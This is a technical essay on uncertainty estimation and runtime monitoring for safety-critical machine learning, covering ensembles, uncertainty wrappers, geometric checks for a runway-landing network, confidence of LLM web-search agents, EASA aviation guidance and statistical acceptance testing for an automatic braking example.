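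Researchers fine-tuned language models many times with different random seeds and kept 100 whose error rates were within three percentage points of the best. On one task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, about 40% of a single model's wrong answers were not sent to review. This fell to about 25% with three models and 15% with all 100. Ten models were enough for most of the improvement, but larger ensembles also sent more correct answers to review.

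Banerjee and colleagues seem too optimistic in describing the remaining risk as close to zero. The full ensemble was wrong in about 17% of cases, so the 15% of errors it missed amount to roughly 2.6% of all cases. The rule for choosing the threshold allowed up to 32% of cases to go to reviewers, and at that limit nearly 4% of the answers the system kept would be wrong. These percentages are imprecise because the test had only about 400 sentence pairs, of which about 11 were missed errors.

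The score also doesn't measure disagreement directly. Four models that all output 0.8 have the same margin as three that output 1.0 and one that outputs 0.2. The score still correlated strongly with disagreement among the 100 models. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a small ensemble will probably score an input as consistent if the average over all comparably accurate models does, but they don't prove that those models are right.

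### Combining several signals

Since each signal misses some errors, a monitor can combine them. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, built SPROUT, a program that computes nine kinds of uncertainty measure and uses a random forest to decide from them whether to withhold the classifier's answer. They trained the forest on the results of eight classifiers on 29 datasets, mostly about network attacks, faked biometric data and hardware failures, and tested it on four other datasets.

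In the best case, a logistic regression was wrong on 22.63% of network data. SPROUT withheld 22.64% of the regression's answers, and none of the rest were wrong. SPROUT did much worse with a decision tree on another network dataset, where it caught half of the errors, but 40% of the answers it withheld were correct. The published figures imply that about 8% of the answers it let through were still wrong, compared with 15% before it withheld any.

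Measures that compare the classifier with other classifiers accounted for 58% of the forest's total feature importance. A measure of how much separately trained decision trees agree with one another accounted for another 29%, and the classifier's own top probability for less than 3%. One of the classifiers used for comparison was XGBoost, which is usually very accurate on tables of data. The logistic regression's excellent result may therefore mostly show that a better classifier was available, which an engineer could use instead.

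### What a wrapper's error bound applies to

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes an uncertainty wrapper, which makes the evidence behind its estimates more explicit. The wrapper treats the model as a black box and uses conditions that people can understand, such as rain, distance or a dirty lens. A decision tree learns which of these conditions are associated with errors and divides the inputs into groups, called leaves. Engineers then run the model on separate data that represent the intended conditions of use and count its errors in each leaf. From these counts, they calculate an upper bound on each leaf's error rate at a chosen confidence level. In operation, each new input gets the bound of its leaf. A separate part of the wrapper checks whether the system is still within its intended area of use.

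The braking example shows what such a bound means. The classifier in effect said "clear" for all 10,000 frames and was wrong in the 40 that contained a pedestrian. Suppose the engineers use these frames to calculate the bounds, treating them as independent. If the tree has no information about the sun, all the frames may end up in one leaf. If it knows the sun's height, it can split them:

| Leaf | Frames | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 99.99% confidence |
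|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frames | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Clear frames | 9,900 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Low-sun frames | 100 | 30 | 30% | 49% |

With a single leaf, a low-sun frame gets a bound of 0.7%, although its average chance of containing a pedestrian is 30%. The bound is still correct because it applies to the average over the leaf. The 99.99% means that if the engineers collected new data many times, the calculated bound would be at or above the leaf's true error rate at least 99.99% of the time. It is not a probability about the frame.

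After the split, the low-sun bound is 49%, far above the 5% braking threshold, so the car can brake. But the low-sun leaf still mixes frames with different chances of a pedestrian. If the chance were 5% in half of its frames and 55% in the other half, the 49% bound would be too low for the second half.

Smaller leaves can be more uniform, but they need more data. A leaf with no errors in 100 frames still has an upper bound of 8.8% at this confidence, and the car would brake every time. Getting the bound below 5% takes at least 180 error-free frames. Successive video frames look alike, so counting each one as independent makes the bound too low.

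Another drawback is that the estimate can jump when a small change in the input moves it into a different leaf, for example when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tested smoother alternatives on a pedestrian detector in simulated traffic. A random forest had a slightly better Brier score than the single tree, 0.119 against 0.122. But the researchers reported that miscalibration contributed 0.113 to the forest's score and only 0.0007 to the tree's.

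These figures probably exaggerate the forest's miscalibration. They seem to have been calculated by grouping predictions with exactly the same value. A forest gives many cases a unique value, so many of these groups contain only one case, and its outcome of 0 or 1 can't match a probability in between. This would explain why the smoothest trees seemed to separate right from wrong detections almost perfectly but had the worst Brier scores.

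A wrapper's bound is useful only if the system can do something safe when the bound is high. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes a vehicle that follows another and uses a model to estimate the leader's grip on the road. Overestimating the grip is safe, but underestimating it is dangerous because the leader could stop sooner than expected. So when the uncertainty is above a limit, a supervisor replaces the estimate with the highest grip the leader could have.

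At 25 metres per second, a lead vehicle with a friction coefficient of 0.5 needs about 64 metres to stop, and one with a coefficient of 1.0 needs about 32. If 1.0 is the worst case, switching to it from 0.5 adds about 32 metres to the safe following distance. The researchers also describe versions that tolerate more uncertainty when a collision would be less severe, or that choose a friction value with an acceptably low chance of being too low. Many systems don't have such an easy fallback. For example, if a camera system can't determine whether the road is clear, braking hard on a busy motorway is also dangerous.

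### Checking the answer against known geometry

The signals so far come from the model, its data or general driving conditions. Sometimes engineers also know facts that a correct answer has to fit. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use the known shape of a runway to check a neural network that helps an aircraft land. The idea comes from satellite navigation, where receivers test whether the signals from different satellites are consistent. For each image, the system does the following:

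1. The network predicts where the four corners of the runway are in the image, with a standard deviation for each horizontal and vertical coordinate.
2. A solver finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these corners, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.
3. The system calculates where the real corners would appear in the image from that position.
4. It compares these points with the network's predictions. After a correction for how the fit responds to errors, it divides each difference by the stated standard deviation and adds up the squares. If the total is too large, it rejects the image.

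The researchers don't rely on the network's standard deviations alone because these can be trusted only on images similar to those it has learned to handle. On an unfamiliar image, the network's prediction may be badly wrong even though its standard deviations are small. The geometric check can catch this because a large mismatch counts for more when the standard deviations are small.

The check still needs good standard deviations. Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns. If the errors follow the stated normal distributions, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. It then exceeds a threshold t with probability exp(−t/2), so a threshold of 9.2 rejects 1% of good images. At 30 images a second, that is about one false alarm every three seconds, so a practical system would need a higher threshold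 or several rejections in a row before raising an alarm.

Valentin and colleagues trained the network on about 10,000 runway images and tested it on 1,261. The version they used for the check had an average error of 0.8 pixels and a typical predicted standard deviation of about 1 pixel. Its calibration curve was close to ideal but showed slight overconfidence. They suggest that a safety-critical version might widen every standard deviation by about 20%, which would fully calibrate it on the test images.

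Without this correction, if the true standard deviations were 1.2 times the stated ones, the total would be 1.44 times too large, and a threshold meant to reject 1% of good images would reject about 4%. But a single factor for every image only corrects the average, so it won't help much with an image where the stated value is ten times too small. Widening the standard deviations by a factor of 1.2 also makes the check less sensitive, since it would lower a total of 12 to 8.3, below the threshold. The paper says in one place that slight underconfidence makes the check more sensitive, but this contradicts its explanation of how the check works.

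To test fault detection, the researchers simulated a network that places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close in every test image. No aircraft position fits these corners, and the totals were clearly separated from those for the normal predictions. This is strong evidence that the check detects large errors of this type, but the researchers tested only one type and size of fault. They also cropped each image around the runway beforehand, so the test didn't cover failures to find the runway.

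The check has a serious weakness because it misses errors that are consistent with one another. If all four corners shift in a way that matches a different aircraft position, the solver finds that position and the total stays small. For example, a network might mark the corners of an identical parallel runway, which would fit the geometry perfectly but make the aircraft appear off to one side. With eight coordinates and six unknowns, small errors in six of the eight independent directions look just like a change in the aircraft's position or orientation. More reference points, such as runway markings, would make more errors detectable. Valentin and colleagues also call for tests on real-world images and in a wider range of conditions before the system could meet regulators' requirements.

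### Confidence during a long task

A language-model agent may take dozens of steps to complete one task, so a monitor also has to decide when to check the agent's uncertainty. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web in *Last Step Matters*. They tested five open-weight models on three question sets and had the agents state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. They also calculated several measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the models gave to each word or part of a word.

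At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure had an AUROC above 0.60, and even after 90% of the steps none reached 0.70. Combining the measures didn't help. Two other ways of asking for confidence showed the same pattern.

The researchers think this is because agents often drop one line of search and start another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, agents changed direction in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Halfway through, an agent may be confident about a lead it will soon abandon, or doubtful just before it finds the right one. In the five steps before the last change of direction, confidence was almost unrelated to success, and it became more informative afterwards, which supports this explanation.

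The agents were also heavily overconfident, despite the good final ranking. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. At the end, the calibration error was still 0.34, and about 24% of failed runs ended with at least 90% confidence. The published averages imply that roughly a third of all answers at that confidence level were wrong. A user who accepted only those answers would be wrong much less often than one who accepted every answer, but still far more often than the stated confidence suggests.

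Li and colleagues also compared two ways of using confidence. In one, the agent stopped to reconsider whenever its confidence dropped during a run. In the other, it finished the run and started again if its final confidence was below 90%. Starting again gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps. Restarting works for web research because a failed search does no lasting harm. If an agent can send payments or change a live system, it may do damage before its confidence becomes informative.

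Early confidence was more useful in coding tasks, where agents change files as they go and switch approach less often. Halfway through those tasks, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. A monitor comparing a failed run with a successful one at that point would still rate the successful run as more likely to fail 22% to 34% of the time, depending on the model.

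## When is an estimator fit for a safety-critical function?

Engineers can't set a pass mark for an uncertainty estimator until they know what its estimates will be used for. A score that ranks the wrong one of two runs as riskier a quarter of the time may be good enough for choosing which code changes a programmer reviews first, but it would be useless for deciding whether a car should brake.

### Starting from the function

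Engineers have to settle which decision the estimate triggers, which of its errors is dangerous, how often that error may happen, and in which operating conditions the limit applies. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, show how much depends on the answers. Their report is a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. It covers a neural network that watches for other aircraft through a camera and advises the pilot. They classified some of its possible failures as follows:

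| Failure | Severity |
|---|---|
| Traffic detection stops, and the system warns the crew | Minor |
| Traffic detection stops without a warning, and no other aircraft is a threat | Major |
| Traffic detection stops without a warning, and another aircraft is a threat | Hazardous |
| Alerts continue below 300 feet, where the system should suppress them | Major |

The system's loss of detection is the same in the first three rows. If the pilots are warned, they know to look out of the window themselves, so the failure is only minor. An uncertainty estimate can provide that warning, and its dangerous error is to report low uncertainty when the detector has failed. Overconfidence is the dangerous error in most safety functions, but the last row shows that too much caution can also do harm. Below 300 feet, vehicles and aircraft on the ground could set off false alerts when the crew is busiest.

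Pai (2025) argues in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that this kind of safety assessment has to shape the choice of performance metrics. *AI Safety* (2025) does this for yes-or-no classifiers by linking their metrics to their failure modes. For the braking system, the share of pedestrians it misses corresponds to failures to brake, and the share of empty roads it misjudges to needless emergency stops. Overall accuracy combines the two, and because most frames show an empty road, it is a poor measure of missed pedestrians.

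The allowed failure rate then follows from the harm the safety team will accept. Suppose a fleet of cars meets a pedestrian in its path 100,000 times a year in low sun. The team allows ten cases a year in which the camera system misses the pedestrian and reports low uncertainty, because it relies on a radar to detect those pedestrians. The limit is therefore 1 in 10,000 of these low-sun encounters. If the team applied the same limit to all driving, a system that failed every time in low sun could still meet it, provided low sun were rare enough.

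### What the evidence costs

Suppose engineers run n independent trials in one situation and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. For small rates that is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and more if there are any failures:

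| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

Engineers have to fix the number of trials in advance. If they keep adding trials until the bound looks good enough, a bad system gets several chances to pass, and the bound no longer holds with 95% confidence.

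A system also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it gets through 30,000 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. At a tenth of the limit, it passes about 74% of the time.

These numbers are for a single situation. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of light and three speed ranges make 60 situations, which would take 1.8 million trials to test. Even then, if the failure rate were exactly at the limit in all 60, about three would pass by chance.

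The trials also have to be independent, so counting video frames as trials can be very misleading. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but a 17-minute drive through one town on one evening doesn't show that a system is safe in low sun. Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. In the first, the network fails on one particular image, and changing a single pixel might correct it, so the next frame is no more likely to go wrong than any other. In the second, the network had little training data for the conditions or the task is harder, so an error in one frame makes an error in the next more likely.

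Correlated errors matter for a car that brakes if any one of three successive frames shows a pedestrian. If the network has a 10% chance of missing the pedestrian in each frame, it misses them in all three 0.1% of the time when the errors are independent, but 10% of the time when the same glare causes the same error in every frame. Engineers often smooth a network's outputs with a filter that combines successive frames, and Cima and colleagues point out that the usual filters assume uncorrelated errors. They therefore want developers to check whether performance is weaker in some region of the operating conditions, even when the average is good.

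### Counting failures in each situation

*CUBICS* offers a way to keep such a count for a component that is already running. The component can run in shadow mode, in which the system records its outputs but doesn't act on them. Engineers divide the operational design domain into situations, each a combination of conditions such as rain and night. For each situation, they count the successes r and the failures s, and compute

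belief = r / (r + s + W) and uncertainty = W / (r + s + W),

where W is a constant, set to 2. The estimated success rate is the belief plus a × uncertainty, where a is the rate that the engineers would assume without any data, set to 0.5. This notation comes from subjective logic, a system for reasoning about opinions that rest on limited evidence. With these settings, it gives the same estimate as ordinary Bayesian updating from a starting point where every success rate is equally likely. If the system isn't sure which situation it is in, it divides the observation. For example, a failure that happened in rain with a probability of 0.8 adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

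In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 trials and stayed less certain in the rarer situations. The researchers then tested a real object detector, YOLOv12, on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a collection of American driving scenes with labels for the weather and time of day. Each person visible in an image counted as one trial. Recall is the share of these people that the detector found:

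| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled estimate is almost the same as the one for clear days, which is based on 4,242 cases. Only 22 cases, fewer than one in a thousand, come from foggy dawns and dusks, and leaving them out would raise the pooled recall by only 0.0004. The detector missed 17 of those 22 people, which a reader could not tell from the pooled figure alone.

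The researchers treat fog at dawn as a case where performance looks adequate but needs more testing, which seems too generous. If the true recall there were 0.65, as on clear days, and the cases were independent, the detector would find five or fewer of 22 people in only about one in 16,000 tests. The 95% range for the recall is roughly 0.10 to 0.44. Twenty-two cases can be enough to show that a system is unsafe, even though they are far too few to establish safety.

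*CUBICS* can also combine the situations into one overall figure, weighted by how often each occurs. This figure has about 21 times as much uncertainty as the pooled one, which better reflects the gaps in the data. But the estimated recall is still 0.653, so the overall figure hides the result for fog just as much as the pooled one does, which is why the separate results for each situation are the useful ones.

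With very little data, the assumed rate a has a large effect. The test images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The formula still gives an estimated recall of 0.33, which comes entirely from the assumption that half of all trucks would be found. The researchers present this as better than an estimate of zero from a single case, which it is if people also look at the uncertainty of 0.67. For fog at dawn, changing a from 0.1 to 0.9 only moves the estimate from 0.217 to 0.283. A low assumed rate would be more cautious for a safety function.

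Mislabelled situations can do more damage. The researchers moved some of the clear-day cases into other situations to imitate a system that misjudges the weather. They conclude that this mainly makes the situations look more alike and doesn't produce falsely precise estimates. But their formula suggests that for a rare situation, the estimate can become both much too high and more certain. If 1% of the clear-day cases, about 42, end up under fog at dawn, the estimated recall there doubles from 0.25 to about 0.51, and the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030. A system that can't recognise fog would be especially likely to make this mistake.

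The experiment measured how often a detector missed people, not how well an uncertainty estimator worked. To test an estimator, engineers could count a miss as a failure only when the reported uncertainty was low. If the detector had reported high uncertainty for 16 of the 17 people it missed in the fog, the car could have slowed down for them, and the estimator might still be useful in fog even though the detector is not.

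### Is the failure rate constant within a situation?

*CUBICS* assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. It acknowledges that failures may cluster, for example among people in dark clothing at night, and that missing a person nearby is worse than missing one who is far away and half hidden.

Suppose that on clear days the detector finds 95% of nearby people and 35% of distant ones, and that the test images contain equal numbers of each. Its recall is then 0.65, close to the reported figure. This is a valid estimate of average recall if every test case is drawn independently from the conditions in which the car will drive, because the number of successes has the same distribution as if everyone had a 65% chance of being found. But 0.65 is not the recall for either group, and the average changes with the proportion of distant people. On a road where 80% of the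 people are distant, the same detector's recall is 0.47.

Engineers can test the assumption by splitting a situation again and comparing the parts. The pooled data fail this test because the detector missed 42% of people on rainy nights and 35% on clear days. If the cases were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance in less than one in a hundred tests. The clear-day cases could also be split by distance or clothing if someone had labelled these features. The foggy cases can't be split usefully, because each half would contain only 11 people. Every split also multiplies the number of trials that a safety claim requires, so at some level of detail engineers always have to assume that the rate is constant.

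The rate can also change over time, for example after a software update or as a camera lens ages. *CUBICS* gives old and new observations the same weight. Suppose a component has failed in 1% of 10,000 trials, and a fault then raises its failure rate to 5%. After another 1,000 trials, the estimate is only 1.4%, and it takes 9,000 more to reach 3%. The researchers plan to try giving old observations less weight, which would help but would also throw away evidence that is expensive to collect.

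### What the official texts ask for

Regulators are still writing the rules for machine learning in aircraft. Cima and colleagues compare a neural network to a sensor whose measurements are correct on average but individually noisy. They warn that softmax probabilities aren't necessarily calibrated, and they say developers should always analyse the calibration carefully, especially if a filter will use the probabilities. They don't say how small the calibration error has to be.

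The most detailed guidance is in a concept paper that EASA published in March 2024 for companies seeking approval. It isn't binding, but it shows what the agency expects to ask for. The paper calls for systems with machine learning to be at least as safe as equivalent traditional ones. Applicants should list the sources of uncertainty and classify each as aleatoric or epistemic. They should reduce aleatoric uncertainty as far as practical and allow for the rest without compromising safety. The paper deals with epistemic uncertainty through its requirements for data and training.

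Where the safety assessment needs numbers, the performance metrics should give a cautious estimate of the probability of each failure. The paper outlines how an applicant might get there:

1. Identify the ways in which the model can fail, and choose metrics that reflect them.
2. Estimate how much worse the model may do on new data than on the data used to develop it, and add this as a margin.
3. Convert the metrics, with their margins, into a probability for each failure.
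4. Work out how later processing, such as filtering, changes these probabilities.
5. Study the cases with unusually large errors, find out where in the operational design domain they gather, and restrict or redesign the system accordingly.

EASA notes that the errors in this calculation are "quantities on average" and that applicants should take this into account. The last step partly does this by looking for regions where the average is misleading. The paper also acknowledges that relating probabilities in machine learning to those in safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

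The paper asks applicants to define their own metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for monitoring in service. It also allows a model's own uncertainty estimates to feed a monitor that contributes to the safety case. Neither its guidance on safety assessment nor the uncertainty chapter by Cima and colleagues sets a numerical limit for an uncertainty estimator or requires its estimates to be right for each input. This is probably sensible, since no test on ordinary data could show that an estimator met a requirement for every input, and a single limit would not suit both a landing aid and a maintenance tool. But it leaves a lot to the judgement of the applicant and the certification team.

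The paper is more definite about where machine learning can't yet be used. Aviation engineers assign each component a development assurance level from A (the strictest) to E, according to how severe the effects of an error would be. On large aircraft, a component whose failure would be hazardous normally needs level B. EASA will initially accept machine-learning components in aircraft only if they don't need level A or B. A draft industry standard from two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), also excludes levels A and B, along with systems that keep learning in operation. So for now, the limit on severity provides much of the protection that a limit on uncertainty might otherwise have to provide.

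Binding rules for aviation may follow. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, that contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA's summary of the proposal contains no numerical limit for uncertainty estimates. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) gave 2026 as the expected date for that proposal.

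The guidance is also moving towards systems with less human supervision. A new draft of the concept paper extends it to operations where the person in charge is remote or absent, so designers can no longer count on a pilot to respond to an uncertainty estimate. EASA (2026) invited comments on the draft until 12 August. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions, and how they will detect drift and falling performance after deployment. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, has drafted *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* because the existing specifications for small aeroplanes don't cover machine learning adequately.

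For cars, the closest equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). *Characterisation of AI*, a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, includes it in an overview of international standards. The standard's published scope covers the risk that AI components cause unsafe behaviour through insufficient performance, systematic errors or random hardware faults, but gives no numerical limit for uncertainty estimates either.

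### Showing the uncertainty to a patient

In medicine, a person usually makes the final decision, so one option is to show them how uncertain the estimate is. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (*BMJ*, 2025), Riley, Collins and colleagues argue that model developers should examine and communicate the uncertainty around each person's estimated risk, instead of giving only a single figure.

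In the earlier heart-attack study, for a patient with an estimated risk of 0.2, the estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.25 across refits of the large-sample model and from about 0 to 0.8 across refits of the small-sample model. If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 0.1, the whole first range supports treatment. The second range includes risks too low to treat, so a doctor who saw it might order another test before deciding.

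Even with this range, a doctor who has to choose immediately still has to go by the average risk, and a narrow range can be falsely reassuring if the refitted models share an error. A hospital that wanted to use the range as a criterion would have to decide how often it may cross the treatment threshold. For example, the hospital might accept a model only if fewer than 5% of patients have a range that includes 0.1. This would check individual estimates, but only for stability.

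### Should safety depend on the estimate at all?

*CUBICS* and EASA's concept paper both accept statistics as part of a safety case, as long as engineers examine particular conditions and keep monitoring the system in operation. Other engineers prefer to treat the model as untrustworthy and make the system safe without relying on it. Cima and colleagues discuss the main example, the ASTM F3269-17 standard for unmanned aircraft. In this standard, a trusted monitor watches the complex function and, if something goes wrong, a trusted switch hands control to a simple recovery function. The complex function can then be a neural network that nobody has fully verified.

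One such design uses a camera and a neural network to steer a taxiing aircraft along a runway centreline. The monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it is too far from the line, or if a conventional vision algorithm's output clearly differs from the network's. It can also stop the aircraft when a second network flags the image as unfamiliar, but the designers don't rely on this check for safety.

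Cima and colleagues consider this a valid solution where it is possible, but they doubt it often is. A taxiing aircraft can easily stop, but stopping on an active runway or a motorway may be more dangerous than carrying on. The monitor may also have to solve the same problem as the network. To catch a traffic detector's failure to detect an aircraft, for example, it would have to detect the aircraft itself. If the monitor has to be that complex, they argue, improving the network would probably produce a more reliable system. Even a perfect monitor only catches the network's failures and doesn't prevent them, so a landing aid that failed on every approach would be switched off safely each time but would still be useless. EASA doesn't recognise the ASTM standard as an acceptable way to comply with its rules.

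They would instead give the network, the filter and the detector of unfamiliar inputs a high assurance level together, and not let a separate monitor lower it. This is also difficult, because the evidence for the network is still an average. A separate check can greatly reduce the evidence needed if its errors are independent. Suppose a car may miss at most one pedestrian in a million. Testing this directly would take 3 million encounters without a miss. If the camera system misses at most 1 in 10,000 and a radar misses at most 1 in 100 of the same people, showing the two limits takes only 30,000 and 300 encounters.

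The saving depends entirely on independence, and EASA's concept paper asks applicants to check that redundant components have uncorrelated errors. To check this directly, engineers would need to measure how often the radar fails when the camera has already failed. If the camera fails once in 10,000 encounters, finding 300 failures would take 3 million encounters, which would cancel the saving. Engineers therefore have to argue for independence from physics. Low sun dazzles a camera but has no effect on a radar, so it is reasonable to treat their errors in low sun as nearly independent. That assumption is much less reasonable when a child is hidden behind a parked van, because neither sensor can see the child.

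The runway system described earlier falls between the two schools, because its check of the network's output against the known shape of the runway is independent of the network but uses the network's stated uncertainties. The two schools therefore disagree less about principles than about how often a simple check and a safe fallback exist. When both exist, it makes sense to use them and rely less on the estimator. Otherwise, the safety case depends partly on the estimate and requires the situation-level evidence described above.

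### An acceptance decision for the braking system

In the braking example, the classifier gives 0.004 for all 10,000 frames, so the car never brakes, although it should whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above 5%. This threshold gives a minimum requirement: in every situation, fewer than 5% of the frames in which the car doesn't brake may contain a pedestrian in its path. If the frames are independent, the test gives these results:

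| Frames | With a pedestrian | 95% upper bound | Meets the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 of 10,000 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Clear | 10 of 9,900 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Low sun | 30 of 100 | 38% | No |

A team would accept the estimator if it tested only the whole set, but would reject it for low sun if it had named that as a situation to test separately. The team would need no further testing to reject it there, because even the lower bound for low sun is about 22%.

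The team then has several options for low sun. The car could brake in every such frame, which would reduce the total harm, but 70 of those 100 stops would be needless, and few drivers would accept that or the risk of being hit from behind. The car could slow down gently instead. Or the team could add a radar and train a new estimator on both signals, but the new estimator would need its own test in low sun.

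The size of that test depends on what the team wants to claim. A low average probability also limits the share of frames in which not braking is the wrong choice, to at most the average divided by 0.05. The table shows how many independent low-sun frames the team would need, all of them frames in which the car doesn't brake and none with a pedestrian in its path:

| Claim about low-sun frames where the car doesn't brake | Frames needed |
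|---|---|
| Not braking is right on average | 59 |
| Not braking is wrong in at most 10% of them | 600 |
| Not braking is wrong in at most 1% of them | 6,000 |
| Not braking is wrong in at most 0.2% of them | 30,000 |

The last row corresponds to an average of 1 in 10,000. In this example, 1% of frames have low sun, so the team would need about 3 million independent frames from ordinary driving to find 30,000 with low sun. Test drives towards the setting sun would be much quicker, but they would have to include the same mix of streets, speeds and seasons as real driving in low sun.

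Passing the minimum requirement in clear conditions doesn't establish that the classifier is fit for use there. The upper bound of 0.17% allows up to 3.4% of the clear frames to have a probability above 5%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when the car fails to brake. In a driverless car, there may be nothing else to prevent the collision. If the team set a limit of 1 in 10,000 frames, the classifier would fail in clear conditions too, because its observed rate is ten times that limit.

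If the system only backs up an attentive driver who hasn't come to rely on it, a missed pedestrian leaves the driver no worse off than in a car without it. The team could reasonably accept the classifier for clear conditions and require the car to warn the driver when low sun makes the classifier unreliable. The classifier can't provide that warning because it gives 0.004 in both conditions. The car could instead use the time, its GPS position and its heading to calculate whether the sun is low and straight ahead. This would produce some unnecessary warnings under cloud and miss glare from a wet road or oncoming headlights, so the team would have to identify and test those situations separately.
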